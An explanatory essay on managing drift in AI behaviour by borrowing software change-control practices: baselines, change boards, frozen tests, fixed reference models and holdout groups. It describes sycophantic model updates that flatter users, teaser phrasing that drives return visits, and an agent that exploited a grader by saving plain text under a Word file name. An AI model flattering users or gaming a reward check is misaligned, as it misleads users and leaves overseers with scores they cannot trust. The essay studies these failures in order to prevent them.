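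Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

Heavy users can have a disproportionate effect on training, whatever the reason for their heavy use. The heaviest user in the study averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, about five times the overall average. If a company samples conversations at random, someone who has five times as many conversations will supply about five times as much of its data. The next version will learn more from the people who use the product most, who in this study also fared worst.

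## Which methods of managing changing requirements carry over to AI?

Software engineers' procedures for handling change requests mostly carry over to AI, but an AI team has to apply them to what the system does as well as to what its documents say. For example, heavy users can gain extra influence over an AI system without anyone proposing it, whereas in a large software program a change like this would normally begin with a written request that somebody had to approve.

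### How far does the comparison hold?

The transit agency ordering a ticketing system and a company training an assistant both answer to people who want different things. Both also learn part of what they want by watching the product in use. The agency found that its gates were too narrow for suitcases, and Cursor had to work out how often a good programming agent should ask questions. In both cases, changes too small to worry anyone can add up to a large one.

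AI companies may even settle some conflicts more explicitly. In its October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's rules for particular products or groups of users, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. If a tutoring company tells the assistant to give only hints, a student can't get the full solution by demanding it. Under the agency's requirement to keep "appropriate travel data," by contrast, a programmer had to settle the conflict between the finance department and the privacy officer.

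The comparison weakens when a change comes through training data. When the agency decides to accept bank cards at every gate, a form records who asked for the change and who agreed to it. There is no such record when an assistant learns to bury the founder's $2 loss. Thousands of users may have contributed to that change by pressing thumbs up, but none of them asked for it.

Engineers can list the parts of the ticketing system that bank cards affect, but they can't make a similar list for a reward change. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every task, so hearts that people give in casual companionship chats can also change how the model reviews a business plan. If engineers later remove the signal but start the next round of training from the current checkpoint, its effects remain. Restoring an older checkpoint removes those effects, but also loses every improvement made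 since.

The two kinds of change also hurt different people. A late change to the ticketing system means rework and delay for the team, so its programmers have a reason to object. Tripling the weight on thumbs ratings takes one edit and a training run, and the team's usage figures may well improve afterward, but users get worse advice. The prospect of rework discourages casual changes to a software project, and an AI team lacks this protection unless it creates some on purpose.

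The case for borrowing the engineers' procedures rests more on reasoning than on measured benefits. Even engineers who value them don't always use them. *COSYSMO Requirements Volatility Workshop* (Valerdi and Peña, 2010) reports two small surveys, mostly of people who worked on military and space systems. In one, 46% agreed that measuring requirements volatility helped them monitor and improve their projects, but 36% said their organizations didn't measure it. In the other, the figures were 82% and 63%.

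### Baselines and impact analysis

The agency's baseline is its signed list of 400 requirements. A behavior specification is a partial equivalent, covering only some of what an AI team needs to hold steady. OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as an interface, not an implementation, and tries to leave out the training recipe because the recipe may change when the desired behavior does not. That is sensible for a public document, but it means the company could triple the weight on user approval without changing the spec.

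An AI team's baseline should therefore also include the reward signals and their weights, the rules for selecting data, the reference model, the system prompt, and a saved checkpoint with its scores on a fixed set of tests. The scores matter because a team can't restore a behavior it never measured. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally shortened a third, according to its *Model Release Notes*. More than three weeks later, it restored the third setting to its earlier value, which it could do because that value was known. A team has no earlier value for a model's tendency to flatter unless someone has tested for it.

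Before approving a change to the baseline, engineers estimate what else it will affect. Lane and Boehm list what determines the effort, including how many components the change touches, how many suppliers are involved, and how closely the suppliers' contracts depend on the requirement. NASA's guidance page *Software Requirements Volatility* recommends automated tools that assess how every proposed change would affect design, code and testing.

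Nobody can trace a reward signal through a language model in this way, so the team has to train a trial version and test it on a wide range of requests, including some that seem unrelated to the signal. The trial also has to include every other change planned for the same release, since OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked good alone. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 training runs. Testing all ten together, then leaving out one at a time, takes only 11. This would identify any single change that the problem depends on, but it could miss the causes if two changes each produce the problem independently.

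### A board with the power to refuse

NASA recommends sending every proposed change to a change control board, which considers the analysis of the change and approves or rejects it. After the main design review, NASA recommends limiting changes to critical matters such as safety, legal compliance and functions essential to the mission.

A board that reviews changes to requirements is of little use if it can't reject them. In his 2009 testimony, Sullivan told Congress that the managers of weapon programs could not veto new requirements. The department also approved the vast majority of proposals for new capabilities without accounting for the resources or technology they would need. It had recently set up boards to evaluate how potential changes would affect programs already under way.

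For an AI system, the board would need authority over reward signals, weights, data rules and release tests, as well as the wording of the specification. As OpenAI describes it, the approval process for its *Model Spec* covers the text. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the new model but could not block its release. The company has since promised to correct this weakness.

The choice of members also matters. An employee who has to raise daily use by 5% can explain a proposal to reward return visits well, but has a conflict of interest in deciding on it. For much the same reason, NASA recommends that an independent team check requirements.

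Going back to a previously agreed version should need less scrutiny than adopting a new one. In June 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, according to the company's notes. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Requiring a board to meet before such a rollback would do more harm than good.

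### Tracing each goal to a test

Engineers link each requirement to at least one test so they can spot any requirement that isn't being tested. Doing this would have exposed a gap at OpenAI in April 2025, when its specification discouraged sycophancy but none of its release tests measured it.

The company has since published something close to such a list. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) identifies 225 important clauses in the *Model Spec* and tests them with 596 short conversations, each with a note explaining what counts as compliance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is at least 6.

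| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's models have come to follow its specification more closely. Part of the gain is artificial, because OpenAI trained the older models under earlier versions of the specification. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers and came first, so some of its lead may reflect a preference for its own style. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower, a difference of about 12 conversations, which is too few to establish a decline.

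With fewer than three conversations per clause, the test can find a rule a model usually breaks, but not one it breaks with 2% of users. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view and warn against taking its absolute scores too seriously, since it gives no extra weight to clauses that matter more or come up more often. The conversations also cover only everyday requests, without images, tricks or real-world actions.

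A team can also trace each reward signal back to the clause of the specification it is supposed to serve. If nobody can name a clause, the signal is adding a goal that nobody has agreed to. If the signal measures its clause only loosely, the team knows to watch the test for that clause.

### Stable increments and NASA's limits

Lane and Boehm propose handling constant change by keeping it away from the people building the current increment, the next part of the system due for delivery. One team builds to a fixed baseline, a second handles new requests and revises the plans for later increments, and a third continuously tests the current work. If a passenger group asks for a new fare while the agency is finishing its ticket machines, the second team adds the fare to the plan for the next release.

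An AI company could do the same by fixing the specification, reward signals, weights and tests for one release while another group studies new feedback for the next. OpenAI already ties each model to one version of its specification. Under a rule headed "No other objectives," it tells the model to pursue only goals that follow from the version it was trained on and from legitimate instructions, and to ignore earlier and later versions.

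Continuous training makes this harder. At one round every five hours, Cursor's Composer could go through 144 rounds in a 30-day increment, and its behavior could change a lot even if the reward stayed the same. Fixing the reward sets only the direction in which training pushes the model, whereas an agency that fixes a requirement also fixes what the gates are supposed to do. An AI team therefore also needs a limit on how much measured behavior may change before somebody reviews it.

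NASA sets such limits for requirements. The acceptable volatility is 40% at the Critical Design Review, where the team settles the main elements of the design. It falls to 20% at the Software Integration Review, which concerns whether the parts work together, and to 10% at the Test Readiness Review, before rigorous testing. For the agency's 400 requirements, that would allow 160, 80 and 40 changes.

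The page doesn't say over what period to count the changes or give references for the numbers, so the limits are better read as warning levels than as measured thresholds. The engineers Valerdi and Peña surveyed had similar expectations. Most expected volatility above 10% while a system was being conceived and developed, and below 10% afterwards.

An AI team could copy the way the limits tighten, though it has no reason to copy the percentages. Early in a release cycle, researchers might try any reward they liked. Once the company had chosen a candidate, they could only fix faults, and during final testing they could make only changes needed to prevent harm.

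The team would also need a measure of change, such as the share of fixed test conversations on which the verdict changes. Suppose that, out of 596 conversations, a candidate passes 20 that the previous version failed and fails 18 that the previous version passed. The score rises by two conversations, or 0.3 percentage points, but 38 verdicts, or 6.4%, have changed. Valerdi and Peña use the term "churn" for requirements that people keep reworking without necessarily adding to their number, and a net score hides similar churn in a model's behavior. Because a model doesn't answer the same way every time, the team should first compare a version with itself to see how many verdicts change by chance.

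### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's process for revising the *Model Spec* resembles change control. Anyone at the company can propose a change. Research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams weigh in, and OpenAI reports that a broad cross-functional group approves the final text. Most proposals follow from public criticism, problems found during development, changes in policy, or new products. The company was pleasantly surprised by how often people agreed once they had written down the tradeoffs precisely.

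It also publishes the results. OpenAI has released the document into the public domain and planned to post new versions regularly on GitHub, a site where programmers track changes to files, though without a blog post for every update. Its release notes describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents that act on a user's behalf; the ban on other objectives |
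| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section on supporting users' real-world relationships |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | More on relationships with teenagers; how to handle false premises; outdated guidance removed |

OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit." This is true of the rules, but a model's behavior can change while the rules stay the same. OpenAI's notes list five changes to the tone or style of its faster models between the December and August updates. One in January made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and one in February made its tone more measured. Both may be consistent with the *Model Spec*, which leaves a lot of room on style. OpenAI announced these changes, but anyone who tracked only the specification would have missed them.

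In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. By that standard, a reward signal that encouraged flattery would be a mistake even if the resulting model passed every test. But outsiders can't check whether the training is consistent with the document, and passages about virtue or wisdom are harder to turn into pass-or-fail tests than a rule about whose instructions take priority.

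The two companies also write for different readers, OpenAI mainly for people and Anthropic mainly for Claude. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to the constitution, as did several Claude models. The models' help may well improve a text that Claude has to interpret, but it could also let the text drift. If training has given a model an unwanted habit, its suggestions could carry some of that habit into the baseline, so human authors need to check the suggestions for it. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

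Anthropic's public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, would satisfy most engineers, and the same practice would suit a constitution. Anthropic issues the policy in numbered versions and provides a "redline" with recent ones, a copy marked to show what changed. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

Evidence that Claude follows its constitution depends partly on Anthropic's own reporting. The company promises to be open about departures from the constitution, for example in the technical reports it publishes with new models. It also says that publishing the document lets people tell intended behavior from unintended. Outside tests such as *SpecEval* are a useful check on both companies.

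### Should the company reward next-day returns?

A hypothetical case shows how the procedures work together. The product team at an AI company asks to add a signal, "user returned next day," to the reward with a weight of 0.1. The team explains in its request that the existing signals measure one answer at a time, and that it wants to reward help that lasts.

The first task is to trace the signal to a goal. Under the company's specification, the assistant should support users' long-term aims, and a return visit is indirect evidence that it does. The specification also includes a commitment, like OpenAI's, to optimize for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." Whether the proposal breaks this commitment depends on why people come back.

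Next, the team estimates the impact by comparing two answers to the meal-kit founder. The complete answer points out her $2 loss and works out a better price. The partial answer points out the loss and offers to look at prices tomorrow. The complete answer scores 0.05 higher on helpfulness, which has a weight of 0.7. But the predicted chance of a return visit is 30% after the complete answer and 45% after the partial one. If the new signal has weight w, then

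complete answer's lead = 0.7 × 0.05 − w × 0.15

The complete answer leads the partial answer by 0.035 without the signal and by 0.020 at the proposed weight. The lead disappears at a weight of about 0.23. Another team has asked to reward longer conversations, which would favor the partial answer by a further 0.025. With both signals, the partial answer wins by 0.005, so the board has to consider the two requests together.

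The analysis should also look for other ways the model could get users to come back. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" OpenAI didn't explain the cause in its notes, but rewarding a model when users return the next day could easily encourage such phrasing.

The board allows a trial in which 10,000 users get a version trained with the new signal at 0.1 and another 10,000 keep the current version.

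| | Current version | With the new signal |
|---|---|---|
| Returned next day | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Returned with the previous day's problem | 600 | 850 |
| Returned with something new | 3,400 | 3,350 |

The entire 5% gain in return visits came from people who returned with the same problem, which a report on return visits alone would not show. Some of them may have been well served, such as a founder who tested the new price and came back with the results. So the team reads a sample of these conversations and finds that most of the users were asking for something the assistant could have provided the day before.

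The board refuses to add the signal to the reward but lets the team keep measuring next-day returns. It invites the team to submit a revised proposal for the next release, with a signal that excludes visits to finish the previous day's work. It records the trial results, its reasons, who made the decision, and what evidence would make it reconsider.

The company's leaders could still pursue more visits whether or not users benefited, but they would first have to remove the commitment to users' benefit from the specification. That might be a bad decision, but it would be a deliberate change rather than drift.

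### Objections to tight control

Sullivan reported that the Defense Department's process for validating a need took up to 10 months on average, long enough for Composer to complete more than 1,400 rounds of training. Lane and Boehm list the number of approvers among the factors that slow a change. A board couldn't meet for every round, but it can approve the reward and the limits on behavior, let engineers update the model within those limits, and step in when a measurement goes outside them. Small changes that are easy to reverse can go through a quicker approval process.

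Developers can also make urgent fixes before updating the document that describes the model's intended behavior. OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress on October 3, 2025, and announced expanded guidance on mental health in the *Model Spec* on October 27. Changing the model first is defensible when people are at risk, provided that somebody has already decided on the new behavior.

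A more serious objection is that a board may protect the baseline at the expense of real needs. This follows from Davis and colleagues' criticism of research on volatility. Board members are likely to hear about harm from a change they approved, but much less likely to hear about people a rejected change would have helped. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Users revealed this need through what they asked, and a company that had treated its 2024 goals as final would have served them badly.

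To reduce this bias, a board can require an estimate of the harm that refusing a change would do, and review rejected proposals again at each release. Deferring a change also does much less harm when the next release is six weeks away than when it is six years away. User signals can inform the board's decisions even when they aren't used in the reward. A rise in conversations about loneliness is a good reason to reconsider what the assistant should do for lonely people, but it doesn't justify training the assistant to do whatever keeps them talking.

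Tight control can also entrench the opinions of the people who wrote the specification. Ratings from hundreds of millions of users aren't necessarily more democratic than a committee of employees, because they don't count users equally and they record reactions to particular answers rather than preferences about general rules. For example, a user who enjoys praise for her own plan might still prefer a rule that assistants should point out fatal flaws.

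Companies can ask people about the rules directly. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and commented on proposed rules. The company made some changes but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Its September 2025 update also drew on a public process that it calls collective alignment. Participants can consider a rule and its consequences before they answer, which someone pressing thumbs up rarely does. However, OpenAI chooses which suggestions to adopt, and the public cannot block a change to the baseline.

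## How can training and testing limit drift while still learning from users?

A model can drift from a company's goals even when the company has agreed on them and decided who may change them. The company can train the model in ways that limit how far user feedback moves it, and test how far it has moved anyway. Most of the published evidence concerns training, and most of it comes from benchmarks or simulated users.

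### Fixed reference models

Keeping the reference model fixed stops the anchor from moving. In the earlier example, where training slightly favored flattery, the share of flattering reviews stopped at 12% with a fixed reference but passed 80% when the company reset the reference every round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that the reference is part of the objective. If a model learns from a mistaken preference and then becomes the next reference, the mistake enters the next round's objective, where training may amplify it.

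Some developers compromise by using a reference somewhere between the original model and the latest one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out what this does over many rounds. Let a be the weight on the latest model, from 0 (a fixed reference) to 1 (a full reset every round). If the reward stays the same, their update rule implies that the logarithm of the odds of flattery eventually rises by

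total rise = (reward advantage / β) / (1 − a)

With the earlier numbers (10% flattery at the start, a reward advantage of 0.1 and β of 0.5), the results are:

| Weight on the latest model | Where flattery settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 1 | It keeps rising toward 100% |

An even compromise costs little here, but a weight of 0.9 eventually does as much damage as ten rounds of full resets.

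Chen and colleagues also show that a fully moving reference can make a model cycle between behaviors. Suppose users prefer short reviews to detailed ones, detailed ones to warm ones, and warm ones to short ones. Training then favors each style in turn and never settles. Without retraining a language model, the researchers applied their update rule to about 5,000 small cases built from human ratings, each with four candidate answers. The more closely the reference followed the latest model, the more the results fluctuated or collapsed onto one answer.

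Pu and colleagues tested the anchor in real training by retraining their application-operating agent without the penalty for moving away from the base model. The runs with and without the penalty looked almost the same for the first half. After about step 70 of 90, the unanchored agent's output lost most of its variety and its score on development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the anchored agent reached 87.3%. On the main test, removing the penalty lowered the score by 7.0 points. There was only one run of each kind, and the reward came from automatic tests, so this is evidence that an anchor keeps output varied and scores rising, but not that it prevents flattery.

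A fixed reference works badly when developers want behavior that the original model almost never shows. Raising an answer to 50% of replies takes a reward advantage of 2.2β if it starts at 10%, but 13.8β if it starts at one in a million. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives this as a reason to update the reference as training moves on to harder examples.

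### Limits on the weight of user signals

A limit on user signals addresses dilution, but it has to apply to their combined effect. In the dilution example, three signals each took 0.12 off the candid review's lead of 0.30, for a total of 0.36. If the company had scaled the signals so that together they could never shift a comparison by more than 0.25, the candid review would still have led by at least 0.05. The company should put the signals on a common scale before applying the limit.

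The limit fails when two answers to a request have nearly the same primary score, because even a small user signal then determines which ranks higher. It also does little to prevent drift when the reference itself changes.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weights automatically during training. Their reward model compares answers on three learned dimensions, which correspond roughly to helpfulness, accuracy and safety, each traded off against something else. The system standardizes the dimensions so that none dominates just because its values are larger, then tracks each one's share of the variation between answers. If the shares move too far from their starting values, a drift controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for diverging from the reference model. It relaxes both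 adjustments once the shares recover.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes (epochs) through the training prompts. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on a public benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Epoch | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.74 | 49.83 |
| 2 | 55.92 | 53.96 |
| 3 | 52.84 | 56.51 |
| 4 | 51.46 | 56.84 |
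| 5 | 47.82 | 56.47 |

The controller evidently prevented a large decline, although a team that stopped at the second epoch would have done nearly as well without it. Oddly, the controlled run was already 3.67 points ahead at the end of the third epoch, when the uncontrolled run's drift measure was 0.11, well below the 0.2 that triggers the controller. The measure may have exceeded 0.2 earlier and then fallen.

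The controller also treats the starting pattern as healthy, so if the reward model scores candor too low from the beginning, the pattern won't reveal it. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the benchmark, so the scores partly reflect that model's biases.

### Feedback that finds faults

A user who complains that a report has no sources has found a fault, whether or not other users would complain. Developers can investigate the complaint and train the system on the corrected behavior, instead of rewarding whatever avoids complaints. Developers who use feedback this way depend much less on a representative sample of ratings.

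Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, automate a version of this for agents that work with files:

1. The agent does a task once, and the user gives one score and one comment.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the task, the attempt and the feedback, and writes a scoring rubric.
3. The agent makes seven more attempts in isolated copies of the original files.
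4. The frozen copy scores these attempts against the rubric, without seeing the feedback, and the agent trains only on those scores.

They tried it with a small Gemma model on 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, then tested the agent on 200 new tasks of each kind.

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| Training directly on the user's score | 37.0 | 44.5 |
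| Rubric and user feedback | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Part of the lead on research tasks comes from extra computing, since direct training reached 38.4 with twice as many updates. A rubric written without user feedback reached 37.4, so the feedback itself added about four points. General abilities such as math and programming did not decline overall.

In one case, the task was to check whether a program matched the paper that described it. The rubric written without feedback rewarded answers for saying that the program matched. After the user's comment, the new rubric rewarded a correct verdict, whether or not the program matched.

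Even when 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading, the agent did about as well as it did with no feedback. It scored 29.0 after 320 tasks, compared with 28.2 without feedback and 32.6 after 300 tasks with accurate comments. However, the misleading comments came with accurate scores, and a larger model played the users, grading against a hidden list of requirements. A real user who wants praise could get "be encouraging about the plan" into the rubric, and the agent would then train on it. To prevent this, a developer would need to check rubrics against the specification.

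Fault-finding also misses any fault that users enjoy. The meal-kit founder will not complain that her review was too kind.

### Fixed rubrics and judges

If a judge learns alongside the model it scores, both can learn the same error. Scores may then rise while quality stays flat, and scores from different months can't be compared. Tan and colleagues froze both the rubric writer and the scorer for this reason. They cite earlier work to support the claim that freezing prevents reward drift, but they did not compare their setup with a judge that kept learning.

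A model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a judge that never changes. In an early version of Tan and colleagues' office tasks, an agent could save plain text under a Word file name and still get partial credit for the wording. In one training run without a file-format check, the reward collapsed after step 40. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any submission without a valid file, and the reward rose steadily.

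Fixed judges also go out of date. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a system that suggests what a user might search for next, trained with a model that predicts clicks. The system's score on one task rose by 7.45 points when the click model was updated each round, compared with 1.03 points when it stayed fixed. The gains stopped after about three rounds. Both figures measure success at attracting clicks, so they show a disadvantage of fixed judges only if clicks are the goal.

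A sensible compromise is to keep the criteria constant and train the judge to apply them better. For example, the rule that a review must state any fatal flaw can stay the same for years, while people label new examples in which a model hides the flaw in a subordinate clause and the team trains the judge on them. Before using an updated judge, the team should check that it still gives the right verdicts on the old examples.

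### Delayed ratings

Early ratings can rank two answers in the wrong order. Asking the founder to rate her review after three months addresses this. With a reflective rating, she also sees what happened, or the answer she didn't get, before saying which answer she would have wanted.

Tang and colleagues' model of an assistant's decisions separates the immediate benefit of a task from the long-term benefit that the user endorses. Their formula multiplies the value of a benefit by a factor γ for each step of delay. If a step is one day and γ is 0.99, a benefit 90 days away keeps about 40% of its value. If γ is 0.9, it keeps less than 0.01%, and the assistant in effect optimizes for this week. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no trial of training on delayed ratings.

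Delayed ratings are hard to use in continuous training because, at one round every five hours, a 90-day rating applies to a model that is 432 rounds old. They are more useful for choosing releases, or for learning which immediate signals predict lasting satisfaction, than for training the next checkpoint.

Survey responses can also be badly unrepresentative. Suppose half the founders who received a certain kind of review failed, and 5% of the failed founders answer the survey, compared with 20% of the others. Failed founders will make up only 20% of the responses. People who have spent three months with a flattering assistant may also judge it by standards it helped to form.

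### Forgetting old preferences selectively

Old ratings become misleading when users' needs really change. The simplest remedy is to give every rating less weight as it ages, but this also discounts lessons that still hold. When users start wanting shorter answers, for example, they still want true ones, so their old ratings of accuracy remain useful.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget only what has changed. Their system is a small network that chooses which of 21 language models' answers to show each user. It keeps a running average of its errors for that user:

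new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the running average error was 0.05 and the latest error is 0.40, the new average is 0.295, and the system's tendency to try answers it is unsure about increases almost sixfold. When an error exceeds the running average, the system also lowers its confidence about the features it misjudged in that answer, but not about anything else.

In a simulation of changing tastes among 1,500 users, the proposed method scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that never updated scored 48.0, lower than the 53.7 from choosing at random. When tastes stayed the same, the proposed method did about as well as always showing the answer with the best predicted rating.

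Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old comparisons, but their simulated rater's preferences never changed. The two results are consistent, because old data helps until the preference behind it changes. The weakness of selective forgetting is that surprising feedback triggers it, whatever the cause, so the system adapts as readily to a user who has grown used to flattery as to one who has learned something.

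These training experiments all measured benchmark scores, clicks or simulated ratings, not drift from an intended goal. Those measures can stay steady while a model becomes less candid. To detect that change, a team needs to test directly whether the model still meets the intended goal.

### Frozen tests and cumulative comparison

The team can write test conversations from the specification, as OpenAI did for its *Model Spec*, and keep them out of training. It should keep the questions, the judge and the pass mark fixed. User ratings don't affect these tests, so the tests can reveal that the model has become less candid even if users like the change, whether it came from dilution, a moving reference or the choice of releases.

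The team's choice of baseline matters just as much. If the company blocks any update that lowers the score on a 100-point candor test by more than 1 point, ten updates that each lower it by 0.8 points would all pass, and the score would fall by 8 points in total.

| Update | Change from the previous version | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 (passes) | −0.8 (passes) |
| 2 | −0.8 (passes) | −1.6 (fails) |
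| 5 | −0.8 (passes) | −4.0 (fails) |
| 10 | −0.8 (passes) | −8.0 (fails) |

When the team compares each update with the one before it, all ten pass, even though the system's candor score falls by a total of 8 points. If the team instead compares each update with the original system, it detects the problem at the second update.

Larger differences are also easier to measure. If about 80% of answers pass and the team tests each version on a separate sample, it needs roughly 20,000 conversations per version to distinguish a 0.8-point drop from chance (at two standard errors). An 8-point drop needs about 200. Using the same conversations for both versions usually reduces these numbers, but a team with a small test set may detect only the cumulative loss.

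The team should compare each candidate with the best version so far as well as with the original. If candor rose from 70 to 80 and then slipped to 71, the latest model would still beat the original, so a comparison with the original alone would miss the decline.

Medical regulators face the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration required algorithms in medical devices to stay locked after approval, and in 2019 it proposed a way to approve updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several approval rules. Rules with no guaranteed limit on errors regularly let performance slip from one update to the next, a decline called "bio-creep." Rules that controlled errors across the whole series of updates slowed the decline and still approved most good updates.

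Errors accumulate even when each test is fairly strict. If a test wrongly approves 5% of harmful updates, the chance that at least one of ten harmful updates gets through is 40%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual protections against this assume the data always come from the same distribution. These protections are therefore least reliable when the patients or users are changing.

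### User groups and long-term holdouts

If an update makes half the answers to 2% of users harmful, the overall score falls by only 1 point, which the limit above would allow. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 from that group. To detect the harm, the team has to sample that group deliberately and test with stored memories like those in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

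Testing by group works only for groups that someone has thought to define. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so the team should retest any worrying result on new conversations before acting on it.

A long-term holdout group is a random sample of users, perhaps 1%, who keep the original version for months while everyone else gets the updates. Comparing the two groups shows whether the gains measured in separate A/B tests add up. Ten updates that each raised return visits by 0.5% in testing should together raise them by about 5%. If users with the latest version return only 1% more often than the holdout group, most of the measured gains were due to luck or novelty.

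Tan and colleagues ran a frozen copy of their agent on the same stream of tasks as the versions that were learning. On office tasks, the agent trained directly on user scores ended up better than the frozen copy on new tasks, but its work averaged 0.44 points worse over the whole stream. Testing only the final version would have missed the worse work users received while the agent was learning.

The holdout must begin before people use the new version, because a product can keep influencing people after they stop using it, as X's ranked feed did. But people in the holdout miss real improvements, and a company can't leave them with a version it knows to be dangerous. If the company compares the groups only on engagement, it won't learn whether people were better off.

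### Metrics that can block a release

The team can't protect a goal by averaging its score with others. If candor falls by 8 points and satisfaction rises by 12, their average still rises by 2. A blocking metric has its own limit, and gains elsewhere can't make up for crossing it. The file check in Tan and colleagues' tasks works this way, since good wording can't offset an invalid file.

Blocking metrics, which set limits a model must meet before release, mainly address drift that comes from choosing which candidate to release. OpenAI had no such limit on sycophancy in April 2025. The team should set each limit before it sees the candidates, because almost any limit looks too strict when it would block a popular candidate. Whoever approves changes to the baseline should also approve changes to the limits.

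Goodhart's law applies to these metrics too if developers start training toward them. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping a second set of tests that the training team never sees and by having people read answers from ordinary use.

### What a fixed anchor preserves

An anchor limits good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the original model flatters in 60% of reviews, and a better reward now scores candor 0.1 higher than flattery, with β again at 0.5. With a fixed reference, flattery falls only to 55% and stays there. If the company resets the reference every round, flattery falls to 17% after ten rounds, because resetting compounds the small correction just as it compounded the small error in the earlier example.

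Umer and colleagues found the same trade-off in their drift controller. With the trigger at 0.2, the model scored 56.51 after three epochs. When they set the trigger at 0.05, the controller intervened almost immediately and the model scored 52.44, slightly worse than with no controller (52.84). They explain that some of the early change was real learning, which the controller undid.

Comparing each candidate with the original version has a similar weakness. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was probably sycophantic already, so a candidate that flattered users just as much would have passed. A frozen test with an absolute standard, such as stating a fatal flaw in at least 95% of cases, would fail a candidate that fell short of it, even if the original version had the same fault.

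*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* proposes periodically updating the reference model that anchors training while restricting its distance from the original. Wolf and colleagues instead started each round partway between the last round's starting model and the model that round produced. Results improved steadily, but this didn't fix the runs that had over-optimized most badly.

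A company can also use one reference model for training and another for testing. It can update the training reference after a candidate passes the frozen tests, but still compare every candidate with the original model. This leaves room for training to improve the model while letting the company see how much it has changed in total.

### Changed needs or a corrupted signal?

Suppose approval of candid reviews falls from 60% to 45% in three months. The company should reconsider its goal if users now need something different, but if something has distorted the ratings, training on them would do harm.

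The mix of users may have changed without anyone changing their mind. If long-standing users still approve of 60% of candid reviews, newcomers approve of 40%, and newcomers now supply three-quarters of the ratings, overall approval is 45%. The team can check this by calculating approval separately for each group.

If the fall remains within groups, a few comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Check | Points to changed needs | Points to another cause |
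|---|---|---|
| Ask current users to rate saved answers from three months ago | They like the old answers less too | They like them as much as before, so the new answers are worse |
| Look at the holdout group | Its approval has fallen as well | Only users of the new version have changed, so the product may have shaped their taste |
| See where the ratings come from | The fall is spread across accounts and topics | It comes from a few accounts, or began when a button moved |
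| Ask people what they want, and why | They describe a new situation or purpose | They still want fatal flaws pointed out |

Nie and colleagues provide another way to check whether preferences have changed when a reward model goes out of date. Their models went out of date quickly, but adding later batches of comparisons to the training data didn't make them worse at predicting choices in the earlier batches. If preferences had reversed, the new labels should have conflicted with the old ones, so the later batches probably covered new kinds of answers. Those labels came from annotators, so a company would have to repeat the check with its own users' ratings.

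These checks can't settle every case. If only users of the new version have come to dislike candid reviews, the team still has to talk to some of them and judge whether they would endorse the change.

Tang and colleagues suggest a useful rule for a related problem. When a user accepts an agent's help, the agent may revise its estimate of what she wants, but only her verified consent changes what it is allowed to do. A company could apply the same rule to its specification, so that ratings change its estimate of what users need but only a recorded decision changes the goal.
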